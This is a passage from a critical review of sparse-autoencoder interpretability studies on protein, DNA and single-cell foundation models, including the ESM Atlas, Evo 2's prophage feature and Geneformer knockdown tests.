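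Feature 0 fires somewhere in 4.6 million UniRef90 proteins, about 2% of the collection, and even the rarest feature fires in about 1.4 million. Many of these activations are probably weak, so a feature firing on a protein is not enough evidence to annotate it. Given these counts, a family with only a few thousand members also seems unlikely to have a feature to itself.

To build the atlas, the researchers grouped proteins by Jaccard similarity, the number of features two proteins share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two proteins with 40 features each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/50, or 0.6. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, an outside summary of the preprint, reports that a threshold of 0.6 gave 230 million clusters, of which 7.7 million had more than 50 members.

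Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* promises connections between proteins that a sequence search would miss. The best example is feature 6716, which fires on the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn that holds the reactive amino acid of many enzymes in position. Neurohive reports that the feature fires on this turn in 75 of 99 relevant enzymes, and that those enzymes have 25 different topologies. A sequence search or a comparison of whole folds would probably not group them. The elbow was already well known, so this is a rediscovery. The 75 of 99 figure measures only recall, and anyone using the feature to annotate new enzymes would also need to know its precision.

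Neurohive also reports that comparing SAE features was better than both sequence and structure search at finding proteins with the same enzymatic function, especially when less than 40% of their amino acids were identical. The results for these distantly related proteins are the most relevant to annotation, because homology search is least reliable for them. However, the comparison used enzymes whose functions were already known.

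### Gene-editing enzymes in the atlas

The preprint's main case study concerns enzymes that cut DNA at a site specified by a piece of RNA. One is Cas12, which belongs to the CRISPR defence systems of microbes and is used in gene editing. TnpB is a related bacterial enzyme, and Fanzors are similar enzymes in eukaryotes, the group that includes fungi, plants and animals. The atlas places them close together although, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), their sequences have little in common. In Benchling's interview *Behind the Model*, Candido says that the same neighbourhood contains a number of new systems, and that users can see which features led to the grouping. Some features separate catalytically active from inactive members of the Cas12 family, according to Neurohive.

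Biologists already knew that the named enzymes were related. *Eukaryotic RNA-guided endonucleases evolved from a unique clade of bacterial enzymes* describes TnpB as ancestral to Cas12 and traces the Fanzors to a single lineage of TnpBs. It is impressive that the atlas recovered this link, because the sequences have diverged so far. However, only the uncharacterised proteins grouped with these enzymes could be new discoveries, and the grouping is a reason to test them experimentally.

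Methods that do not use SAEs can also find such enzymes. *Structure-Led Exploration of the Metagenome Yields Novel RNA-Guided Nucleases* describes a search that compares predicted folds. The search found compact RNA-guided enzymes with extremely low similarity to known ones. Running this search and an SAE-based one on the same metagenomic sequences would show whether SAE features reveal enzymes that fold comparison misses.

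Candido's other example is TMEM65, a membrane protein linked to mitochondrial disease. Its function was unknown, but in the atlas it resembled proteins that carry ions across organelle membranes. Candido says recent experiments have since confirmed the connection by showing that TMEM65 exchanges sodium for calcium. He doesn't date the atlas analysis, so it is unclear whether it came before the experiments and counts as a prediction. He also says conventional homology search cannot detect functional signals of this kind, but he describes no profile or structure search for TMEM65 in the interview that would show this.

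The laboratory tests in the release validate protein design, not the SAE features, their descriptions or the annotations in the atlas. Researchers used ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC, to design proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. They adjusted each sequence until it scored well on ESMC and ESMFold2, without using SAE features. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound their targets, as did 15–29% of those based on antibodies.

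Neurohive reports that a linear model with 108 features predicts laboratory measurements of how mutations change the activity of Src, a well-studied kinase, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This suggests that the features contain information about function, but it doesn't test them on a protein of unknown function.

Most of the atlas consists of poorly characterised metagenomic sequences, which are the hardest to check by structure. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, the computational biologist Martin Steinegger asks how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones. His team found that the original ESMFold was not especially good at predicting unusual structures, particularly in metagenomic data.

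### Predicting what an enzyme does

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, tested the Biohub features on 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes. Enzymes have a hierarchical code. In 3.4.21, for instance, the 3 means that the enzyme is a hydrolase, which breaks bonds using water, the 4 means that it acts on bonds between amino acids, and the 21 means that it uses the amino acid serine to break them. The researchers trained logistic regressions to predict the first three numbers, which define 161 subclasses in their data, and tested them on 974 enzymes.

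| Method | First guess correct | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter sequence fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp (BLAST for proteins) | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE features, on or off | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE features, on or off plus strengths | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no relative in the training data for 123 of the test enzymes, and these count as errors. When it did find one, its first prediction was right about 92% of the time. The features are therefore most useful for those 123 enzymes, where the on-or-off features had the right subclass among the top five predictions 62.1% of the time. A biologist could run BLASTp first and use the features when it finds no relative.

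The figures for the features need some caution because the paper's breakdown by sequence similarity contradicts them. In that breakdown, the on-or-off features give the correct answer within five guesses for 65.6% of enzymes in the least similar group, which contains 61% of the test enzymes, and for at most 95.5% in any other group. Those results would limit the overall score to about 77%, below the reported 88.5%.

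A harder test simulated the discovery of a new kind of enzyme. For each of the 60 largest subclasses, Hu and colleagues removed the subclass from the training data and had the classifier predict only the first number of its enzymes' codes, which has seven possible values. The classifier was right for 47.7% of the held-out enzymes when it used SAE features and 26.6% when it used sequence fragments, compared with 14.3% for uniform guessing. Accuracy ranged from 68.3% for hydrolases to 22.6% for isomerases, which rearrange the atoms within a molecule.

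Hydrolases make up 22.6% of the dataset, so always answering "hydrolase" would score about 23% if the held-out enzymes have a similar mix. This is a stricter baseline than uniform guessing. Compared with it, the sequence fragments provided almost no useful information for this task, while using the features about doubled the score.

Hu and colleagues did not run BLASTp, a homology search, in this test. It might have recovered some of the same relationships, because enzymes in different subclasses can share an ancestor. For example, the feature most informative about oxidoreductases marks a fold that binds the helper molecule NAD(P)H and occurs in many oxidoreductase subclasses. The 47.7% result therefore shows an advantage only over sequence fragments.

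The paper also lists 169,859 enzyme-like candidates from the ESM Atlas, none of them confirmed. Hu and colleagues took clusters with no characterised members and kept those with a Pfam domain that had a word such as "hydrolase" or "kinase" in its name. This selection did not use the SAE features. Pfam, a database of protein families, assigns domains by profile search, a form of homology search, so every candidate already had a clue to its function. The paper's breakdown by enzyme class covers only 24,567 of the candidates, about 14%.

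### Where homology search falls short

Many SAE features probably duplicate homology search. *RumiFold* (2026) trained an SAE on ESMC's activations and compared its features with more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts. It could label 21.3% of the features, and most of those detect a protein family or domain by firing on a few amino acids in each member. A profile search does much the same job. Features for active sites would be more helpful in annotation, because relatives with the same fold can differ in just the few amino acids that form the active site. However, only 7 of 69 active-site concepts had a feature of their own. The number rose to 13 with activations from the paper's own model, which learns to fold proteins, and to 19 after that model was also trained on the Gene Ontology.

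Short motifs are another promising target. A motif of five or ten amino acids is too short for an alignment to distinguish it reliably from chance, and unrelated proteins can evolve the same motif independently. Hou, Liu and Shen adapted an SAE to such motifs in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*. They added a training loss term that penalises an amino acid if its active features differ from those of every close neighbour. This encourages features to fire on short continuous stretches. They trained 40,960 features on ESM2 and compared them with 270 experimentally verified motifs.

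The best feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE. A feature that fired on 76% of a motif's amino acids and nowhere else would score 0.88. Luck may have raised both scores because some motifs have as few as 20 amino acids in the data. The difference between the two scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score alone.

A feature with a high AUROC can still produce too many false positives to be useful for annotation. One MotifAE feature has a median AUROC of 0.97 on 25 motifs found only at the end of the protein chain. It fires at the end of 96% of proteins known to have such a motif, but also at the end of 39% of randomly chosen proteins. If one protein in a hundred had such a motif, only about 2% of the proteins it flagged would have one. Some of the apparent errors may be uncatalogued motifs, but the score can't separate those from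 false positives.

Biochemical tests could separate them, but almost none have been done. Neither Simon and Zou nor Hu and colleagues tested a candidate in the laboratory, and all three checks in Silberg and colleagues' pipeline are computational. TMEM65 is the only case here with biochemical evidence, which came from separate studies.

Researchers could test a feature's annotations on proteins that it flags but that profile and structure searches both miss. They could produce a few dozen of these proteins, with the same number of unflagged proteins as controls, and measure the predicted activity in each. In flagged proteins that are active, they could then replace the amino acid on which the feature fires. If a protein loses its activity but still folds, that would support both the annotation and the position the feature marked.

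## Features of DNA language models

DNA language models take genome sequences as input, written as strings of the four bases A, C, G and T. This includes DNA that cells don't translate into protein, which protein models leave out. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, learns by predicting each base from the ones before it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, preprint, February 2025) describes a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion bases, and another with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion. The training data cover bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), but exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, for safety.

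Genomes have much less annotation to check features against than proteins do. Only 1–2% of human DNA codes for protein, and most of the rest is unannotated.

Evo 2's training was also not entirely free of labels. The researchers used gene annotations to choose sequences around genes. Some training examples contained only the exons of one gene (the parts that cells keep when they edit its RNA), with 32 extra bases around each exon and a special marker joining them. In a later stage of training, the researchers inserted tags that give an organism's lineage from domain to species, placing them every 131,000 bases in bacterial and archaeal sequences and at the start of every sequence from a large viral collection. Evo 2 was not trained to predict the tags, but it could use them to predict the bases that followed. The training data therefore contained hints about where exons end and which sequences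 are viral, and Evo 2 has features for both.

### Ancestry and composition

Related species have DNA with a similar composition. They tend to have similar proportions of G and C, prefer the same codons (the three-base sequences that code for amino acids) and share the same common short sequences of bases. These patterns run through the whole genome, so almost any stretch of DNA carries some information about its species.

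In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, Goodfire, the interpretability company that trained Evo 2's SAEs, measured how strongly ancestry shapes the model's activations. It took random regions of DNA from more than 2,400 bacterial species and averaged the activations for each species. Ten dimensions were enough to reproduce evolutionary distances between species with a correlation of 0.98, or about 0.9 for branches of the tree not used in the fitting. These dimensions held about 70% of the variance between the species averages. Their share of the variance between single stretches of DNA would be lower, because averaging removes most of the differences between regions. Counts of combinations of up to four bases predicted a species' position in this space with a correlation of about 0.9, so much of the apparent family tree can be recovered from DNA composition.

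Shared ancestry can make it hard to identify features with a function. If most known antibiotic-resistance genes come from one family of bacteria and the comparison genes come from others, a feature that activates on DNA from that family will look like a resistance feature. Removing one "ancestry feature" would probably not help, because ancestry is more likely to be spread over many features. Goodfire says SAEs capture curved structures like the evolutionary tree poorly.

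A better solution is to choose the comparison genes carefully. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome. In nearly all pairs, the lengths were within 20% of each other and the GC content was within 5 percentage points. A linear probe on Evo 2's activations still distinguished resistance genes from their paired genes with an AUROC of 0.888, so the activations contain information about resistance beyond ancestry and GC content. Individual SAE features were less consistent than the probes. The paper selected and displayed those features on the same data and describes them only as candidate associations.

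### The Evo 2 sparse autoencoder

The peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in Nature in March 2026. Its abstract is slightly more cautiously worded than the preprint's, saying that Evo 2 learns representations "associated with" biological features rather than that it "autonomously learns" the features. The details below come from the preprint.

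The main SAE has 32,768 features and takes as input activations of 4,096 numbers from layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. It uses BatchTopK, which keeps the $64B$ largest strengths across a batch of $B$ bases instead of exactly 64 for each base. Each base has 64 active features on average, but the number can be higher in complicated regions and lower in simple ones.

The sparse autoencoder was trained on Evo 2's activations for one billion bases, split evenly between prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and eukaryotes. The prokaryotic half came from 2,752 complete genomes and the eukaryotic half from gene-rich regions of 16 species. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team focused on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. Known biology therefore influenced the choice of layer, as it did in several of the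 protein studies.

Brixi and colleagues matched features to annotations using a method they call contrastive feature search. They averaged each feature's activation over sequences that contain a concept and over sequences that do not, then looked for the largest differences. The subtraction removes features that are equally active in both sets. This includes features for a species only if both sets come from the same genomes.

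For parts of human genes, they used a stricter score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the element and 0 outside it. The score is the total activity inside the element minus three times the activity outside, so it is positive only if more than three quarters of the activity falls inside. A feature with 80 units inside and 20 outside scores 20, while one with 70 inside and 30 outside scores −20. The researchers applied this score to 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1 and chose the final features by eye from the top 20.

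### Genes, exons and protein structure

| Feature | What it marks | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 15680 | Coding sequence | Human chromosome 1 |
| 28339 | Introns, which cells cut out of the RNA | Human chromosome 1 |
| 1050 | First bases of an exon after an intron | Human chromosome 1 |
| 25666 | Last base of an exon before an intron | Human chromosome 1 |
| 28741 | Alpha helices in the encoded protein | *E. coli* genes |
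| 22326 | Beta sheets in the encoded protein | *E. coli* genes |
| 24278 (second SAE) | Frameshifts and premature stops | Mutated human genes |
| 19746 | Prophages (phage DNA inserted into a bacterial genome) | 100 prokaryotic genomes |

The coding-sequence feature fires on both human and bacterial genes. Shared ancestry cannot easily explain this, because humans and bacteria are very distantly related and organise their genes differently.

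The frameshift feature, number 24278, has the best control. It comes from a second SAE trained only on eukaryotic DNA. Brixi and colleagues compared human sequences of 8,192 bases before and after a single mutation. Deleting one base from a gene shifts the reading frame, so the cell misreads every later codon, but the species and overall composition stay practically unchanged. The feature fired much more after frameshifts and premature stop codons than after milder mutations. The researchers selected it on 100 sequences and calculated its precision, recall and F1 on 500 others.

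The test of the exon features was weaker. The researchers scored them on 1,000 human genes and plotted precision, recall and F1, but did not discuss the values in the text. For exon starts, they counted the first 25 bases of each exon as correct, a length they chose to match where feature 1050 fires. The feature's score therefore partly reflects a definition fitted to its behaviour, and a comparison with a splice-site predictor would need a definition of exon starts fixed in advance.

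The exon features also worked on a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. But the training data did include the genome of the African elephant, which differs very little from the mammoth's, and the mammoth's exon positions came from a comparison with the elephant. The result therefore shows a modest kind of generalisation, to a close relative of a species in the training data.

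To find features related to protein structure, the researchers correlated each feature with the helices and sheets in predicted structures, separately for every *E. coli* gene, and picked the features with the highest average correlation. Differences between species can't affect a correlation within one gene, but a feature for the codons of amino acids that are more common in helices would also correlate with helices. Predicting the helices from the codons alone would give a baseline for judging feature 28741.

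### The viral-DNA feature

Feature 19746 comes closest to discovery because Brixi and colleagues also looked at where it is active outside the existing annotations. They found the feature using labels from geNomad, a program that detects viral sequences using a neural network and similarity to known viral genes. In the 100 genomes, the feature was more active in prophages than in other sequences of the same length from the same genome, so a bacterium's ancestry doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers appear to have chosen and evaluated the feature on the same genomes.

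They then examined the three regions where the feature fired most strongly outside those geNomad had marked. These contained genes often found in prophages, such as those for integrases, which insert DNA into a genome, and invertases, which flip a stretch of it. The three regions could plausibly be unannotated prophages, but the researchers did not confirm this by other means.

The feature also fired in a CRISPR array in *E. coli*. Bacteria use these arrays to store short pieces of DNA from past invaders, called spacers, between copies of a fixed repeat. Since many spacers come from phages, Evo 2 could simply have memorised the phage sequences. To test this, Brixi and colleagues changed the array in three ways:

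- With every spacer scrambled, the feature fired as before.
- With every repeat replaced by the same scrambled sequence, the feature no longer fired on the first two spacers.
- With every repeat replaced by a different scrambled sequence, the pattern disappeared.

The feature seems to recognise the arrangement of the array, in which varying pieces of DNA lie between identical repeats. Memorised phage DNA can't explain the first result, because the scrambled spacers match no phage. The second result suggests that the natural repeat isn't essential either, because the feature responded again once the artificial repeat had appeared a few times.

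This experiment rules out memorisation of the spacers as the explanation, but only at one site in one genome. It doesn't show how the feature recognises whole prophages, where it could still depend on familiar phage genes. Scrambling or replacing those genes would test this. The experiment also shows that the feature fires on random letters that have never been part of a virus, which is a weakness in a detector.

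Because the team released the SAE publicly as *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*, others could test the feature. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, with 386 prophages that experts had annotated. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

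$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct positive and negative calls, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. Guessing gives an MCC of 0, and a perfect detector has an MCC of 1. For a rare target such as prophages, a detector with precision and recall both at 0.64 has an MCC of roughly 0.64.

Feature 19746 had an average MCC of 0.636 after smoothing and filtering, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and 0.794 for geNomad. Nearly matching the classifier is impressive for one feature from an SAE trained without prophage labels. The feature fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired mostly elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have had too little training on some groups of bacteria, or that it spreads information about phages over several features.

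The same study shows how much composition can contribute. A linear probe on an untrained Evo 2, with random weights, separated 8,000-base phage fragments from bacterial ones with an MCC of 0.704, compared with 0.974 for the trained model. GC content accounts for little of this separation, because a classifier built on the trained model scored only 0.123 on fragments with their bases shuffled. The untrained network probably preserves finer patterns of composition, such as which short combinations of bases are common. Training an SAE on the untrained network's activations would show whether those patterns are enough to produce a feature like 19746.

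Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions outside the known prophages that at least two of their classifiers had flagged. They judged 22 likely to be phages and 92 possible. The other 191 had only weak phage signals, looked unlikely to be phages, or were other kinds of mobile DNA. None of these regions came from the SAE feature, but the results are a reason for caution about the three regions that Brixi and colleagues examined. Some of those three may be other kinds of mobile DNA, which often carry integrases too.

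### Binding sites for regulatory proteins

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Each tends to bind to a short pattern of bases, called a motif. Brixi and colleagues searched 1,000 human promoters, the stretches just before genes, for features that repeatedly activate on the same pattern. They ranked features by how consistent the surrounding bases were, inspected the highest-ranked ones by eye and compared their patterns with a motif library. Some closely resembled known motifs. In their preprint, they show examples but don't report what share of the features matched.

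In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) scored features directly against binding sites in a much smaller model, HyenaDNA-small-32k, which was trained only on the human reference genome. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's third layer and tested it on chromosome 14, using binding sites from the JASPAR database. They counted a feature as "on" at a base if its strength was above 0.15.

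The study found features for individual bases, such as feature 357, which fires on cytosine (C), and features that match the motifs of two zinc finger proteins and one MADS-box protein. It plots precision, recall and F1 for each match and describes precision as relatively high and recall as variable, but gives no values in the text.

A cytosine feature is not evidence that HyenaDNA has learned any biology, since even the shuffled ESM2 had features for single amino acids. The motif features are more interesting, but JASPAR predicts its genome-wide sites by scanning the DNA for each motif. A match therefore shows that a feature recognises a pattern of letters, not that a protein binds there in a living cell.

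Repeated DNA can also produce such matches. The Alu element, for example, has more than a million copies in the human genome. If a motif occurs inside a common repeat, a feature that responds to the repeat will match the motif too. Scoring the feature separately inside and outside repeats would help show whether it responds to the motif or the repeat. Brixi and colleagues reduced the influence of repeats in Evo 2 by giving them a tenth of the normal weight in training.

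Tools for this work are still at an early stage. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library that includes an SAE for DNA models, describes its interpreter as an initial step rather than a fully validated tool for discovery.

### Promoters and regulation in five species

CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) tested the Evo 2 features on 1,500 snippets of 200 bases from three plants and two mammals. A simple classifier used the features to separate promoters from the beginnings of genes within each species. The AUROC was 0.889 in *Arabidopsis*, 0.763 in potato, 0.636 in rice, 0.545 in humans and 0.500 in mice.

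The same features separated species far more easily. With 50 promoters from each species, the AUROC was 1.000 for every pairing of a plant with an animal and for rice against either of the other plants. It was lower for *Arabidopsis* against potato (0.906) and human against mouse (0.774). This fits Goodfire's finding that ancestry is prominent in Evo 2's activations.

In its most ambitious test, the institute tried to predict from a promoter's features whether a regulator switches the gene on or off. The correct answers came from experiments that had changed the regulator and measured the gene's response. With 50 genes switched on and 50 switched off, the AUROC was 0.506 in *Arabidopsis* and 0.570 in humans, both consistent with guessing.

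CAIRN Institute ran this test within each species, so differences between the species could not inflate the score. Suppose it had pooled the two, and 80% of the switched-on genes but only 20% of the switched-off genes had come from *Arabidopsis*. Because the features separate *Arabidopsis* from humans perfectly, a classifier could have reached an AUROC of 0.80 from species alone, without using any information about regulation.

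These results are weak evidence. With 50 genes per group, chance alone moves the AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, so the test could have missed a weak signal. The snippets are also much shorter than the 16,384-base stretches the SAE was trained on, and Evo 2 has almost no context at the start of each snippet. In mammals, the GC-rich DNA of a promoter often continues into the beginning of the gene, which makes those two regions especially hard to tell apart. A lack of mammalian training data does not explain the results, because the SAE's 16 training eukaryotes included human, mouse, macaque and marmoset.

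One reported result is also hard to explain. CAIRN Institute counted 3,565 features that differ strongly between human and mouse but only 345 between *Arabidopsis* and potato, even though the classifier separated the two plants better. A single feature at the threshold for a strong difference would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 if its activation strengths were normally distributed. Thousands of such features together should do much better than the classifier's 0.774 for human and mouse, unless they are nearly copies of one another. The test also has no baseline using Evo 2's original activations or counts of short base combinations, so a low score could be due to the SAE, Evo 2 or the difficulty of the task.

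The main problem may be that the bases before a gene don't contain enough information to predict whether the gene is switched on or off. One regulator can switch a gene on while another switches the same gene off, and the effect also depends on the cell. These bases are the same in nearly every cell of the body, so they can't show which regulators are present. Pleiades, a DNA model that also reads methylation, has some information about the state of the cell. Experiments that knock down one regulator at a time measure each regulator's effects directly.

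## Gene regulation in single-cell models

Cells with the same DNA differ in which genes they use. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each cell, and biologists call the counts the cell's gene expression. Expression differs between a blood cell and a kidney cell, and between a resting cell and a dividing one.

Geneformer and scGPT are the best-known foundation models for such data. Each was trained on about 30 million cells to predict hidden genes from the others in the same cell. The review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* describes how their inputs differ. Geneformer receives a ranked list of genes without their absolute expression levels, with the genes that are unusually active in that cell near the top. scGPT receives each gene with a coarse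 expression value. Both models compute an activation for every gene in every cell.

A model can do well at this task without learning which genes control which. If genes A and B always rise together, it can predict B from A whether A switches on B, B switches on A, or a third gene controls both. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change A and see what happens to B. Biologists have done this for thousands of genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells, so researchers can compare features with the effects of these interventions.

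### Two feature atlases

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE on every layer of both models. Each SAE has four times as many features as the activation has dimensions and keeps 32 features active per gene.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used to train the SAEs | 2,000 K562 cells | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
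| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers per activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features that fire, all layers together | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Average share of features annotated | 52.4% | 31.0% |

To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov compared gene sets from five databases with the 20 genes on which the feature fires most strongly on average. The Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes that take part in the same process. STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST lists the known target genes of transcription factors. One feature in Geneformer's first layer fires most strongly on *MKI67*, *CENPF*, *TOP2A*, *CDK1* and *AURKB*, which all have roles in cell division.

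The annotation rates of the two models are hard to compare. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT spreads information more evenly over its features, but the SAEs were also trained on different cells.

### What an enrichment test can show

The comparison with gene sets uses Fisher's exact test. It asks how often 20 genes drawn at random would overlap with a gene set at least as much as the feature's 20 genes do. With $N$ genes in total, $K$ of them in the set and an overlap of $m$, the probability is

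$$P = \sum_{j=m}^{20} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{20-j}}{\binom{N}{20}}$$

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 genes belong to a cell-division set. A random list of 20 genes contains 0.2 of them on average and has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of containing four or more. Because Kendiukhov tested each feature against thousands of gene sets, Kendiukhov adjusted the results to keep the expected share of false matches below 5%.

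A feature can therefore be annotated even if most of its 20 genes have nothing to do with the label. Annotated Geneformer features match about eight terms each on average, so an annotation often doesn't settle what the feature represents. The result also depends on which genes count as the background, which the paper doesn't specify. K562 cells divide constantly, so if the background includes genes they never express, even a random sample of their active genes may look enriched for cell division.

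The test finds co-expressed genes easily because cells tend to switch on genes at the same time when those genes work together. A dividing cell needs dozens of cell-division genes at once, so their counts rise together, and the databases group the same genes because of their shared role. Any method that groups co-expressed genes will produce enriched lists, even if it has no information about which gene controls which. Few of the annotations concern regulation. In Kendiukhov's supplement, TRRUST was the top source for only 60 of the 2,583 annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer.

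*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* applied an SAE to another model, AIDO.Cell, and found Gene Ontology matches for about 64% of the SAE's features, compared with about 34% of the original neurons. But Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, added a baseline that the DINOv3 scene experiment lacked, using random directions in the same activations with negative values set to zero. These matched Gene Ontology and Reactome terms at least as often as the features of trained TopK SAEs. The activations evidently contain so much co-expression that almost any direction picks up some of it. An annotation rate of 52.4% is therefore evidence about what information Geneformer's activations contain, but very weak evidence that the SAE has separated that information into meaningful features.

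### The knockdown test

Biologists use CRISPRi to lower the activity of a chosen gene by blocking the cell from copying it into RNA. Kendiukhov took K562 cells in which one of 100 genes had been knocked down this way, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, and ran 20 cells per gene through Geneformer and the layer-11 SAE. A feature counted as responding if its strength in these cells differed clearly from its strength in untreated cells. For the transcription factors, a second test checked whether a responding feature's top 20 genes were enriched for the factor's known targets.

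Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, and the average knockdown changed about 2.5. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) changed a feature that matched their known targets, far below the 30% that Kendiukhov had defined as success.

Even the three matches may be luck. If the enrichment test has the usual 5% chance of a false match for each transcription factor, we would expect 2.4 false matches out of 48.

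K562 is a single cell type that uses only some transcription factors, so training on it alone might have kept the SAE from learning the right features. To check this, Kendiukhov retrained the SAE on an equal mix of activations from K562 and from immune, kidney and lung cells. At layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors had a match, compared with 0, 4 and 1 at the other three layers tested. The five factors at layer 11 included none of the original three, as we would expect if most of the matches were accidental. The retrained SAE also had slightly fewer features with a transcription factor among their top genes. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself.

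### Whether Geneformer is to blame

The retraining experiment changed only the cells on which the SAE was trained. It kept the same dictionary size, 32 active features, target list and small number of knockdown cells, any of which could also explain the result. At layer 11, the original SAE leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could contain information about individual regulators. With 20 cells per knockdown, the test can miss small changes. The responding features for one factor together cover only about 50 genes, so the test could not count most of its targets.

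Passing this test would not have proved that Geneformer represents causal relationships between genes, which makes the result harder to interpret. The input came from cells that had already responded to the knockdown, so the test did not require any prediction. It required only a feature that groups the targets of one transcription factor. Co-expression could produce such a feature, because the expression of genes with a common regulator often rises and falls together.

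A useful control would test, without the model, whether the genes that changed in the same 20 cells were enriched for TRRUST targets. If they were not, the features would have been unlikely to match those targets either.

The target list does seem to matter. A follow-up with the same SAEs, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), set single features to zero, measured the effect on features in later layers, and turned the results into predictions about pairs of genes. The predicted pairs of transcription factor and target appeared 1.12 times as often as expected by chance in TRRUST, and 2.06 times as often in a list based on ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that finds where a protein binds to DNA.

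TRRUST is incomplete, so some true targets are counted as errors. But the ChIP-seq list is too inclusive. It gives each factor more than 8,000 targets on average, or 37.5% of all possible pairs, and binding near a gene doesn't prove that the factor regulates it. Transcription factors also tend to bind near active genes, so part of the enrichment may arise only because the model's predictions concern genes that are active in K562 cells.

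The follow-up also compared its predictions with the knockdown data. For 785,087 pairs of genes in K562, the predicted direction of change was right 52.08% of the time. Chance agreement would be 52.06%, because most of the predicted changes and more than half of the measured ones were decreases. For the 3,545 pairs supported by ChIP-seq, accuracy was 0.89 percentage points above chance. Kendiukhov calls this a weak but detectable signal. However, it could easily be noise, since the standard error would be about 0.8 points even if the pairs were independent.

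Similarly, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that attention weights predicted the effects of perturbations less well (AUROC 0.70) than simple properties of individual genes did (0.81 to 0.88).

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why these models might learn little about regulation. In models they trained from scratch, a fixed offset for each gene and three numbers per cell could reproduce 80% of the variation in the predictions beyond dataset averages. The most important of the three numbers tracked sequencing depth, roughly the number of RNA molecules the experiment captured. In the published scGPT, cell type mattered more, and the three numbers explained 47% of the variation that the gene offsets didn't. A model that can solve much of its training task from depth and cell type has little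 need to learn what each transcription factor does.

In *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that single-cell models do contain knowledge of gene regulation and that earlier methods failed to extract it. They varied the expression value that scGPT receives for one gene and measured how strongly its prediction for another gene responded. They then trained a small network on known regulatory links to predict links from these responses. On other datasets, the network reached an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.743, compared with 0.569 for the older method of setting a gene's expression to zero and 0.5 for random guessing.

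The improvement is largest on networks of associations. The small network had learned from STRING, whose links need not be causal. On the one test network built from experiments that switched genes off or on, it scored 0.537, slightly below the older method's 0.578. A method can also score well on curated lists by recognising well-connected genes. Zhang and colleagues found that they could almost separate true pairs from false ones using only the number of TRRUST links each gene has.

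In interviews published as *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's lead developer reports that the model identified a previously unknown transcription factor in heart muscle cells, which the team then confirmed with experiments in cells. This prediction came from the model's outputs, without an SAE, and one success doesn't show how often such predictions are right. It does make it unlikely that Geneformer has no regulatory knowledge at all. Many methods have found little such knowledge in Geneformer, so the model itself is probably part of the problem, but training a probe on its original activations to recognise knockdown effects would test this better than retraining the SAE.

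### Removing single features

Kendiukhov also tested whether features influence the output. For 50 well-annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer, the experiment set one feature to zero, ran the remaining layers, and compared the change in the predictions for two groups of genes:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{average change for genes in the feature's annotation}|}{|\text{average change for all other genes}|}$$

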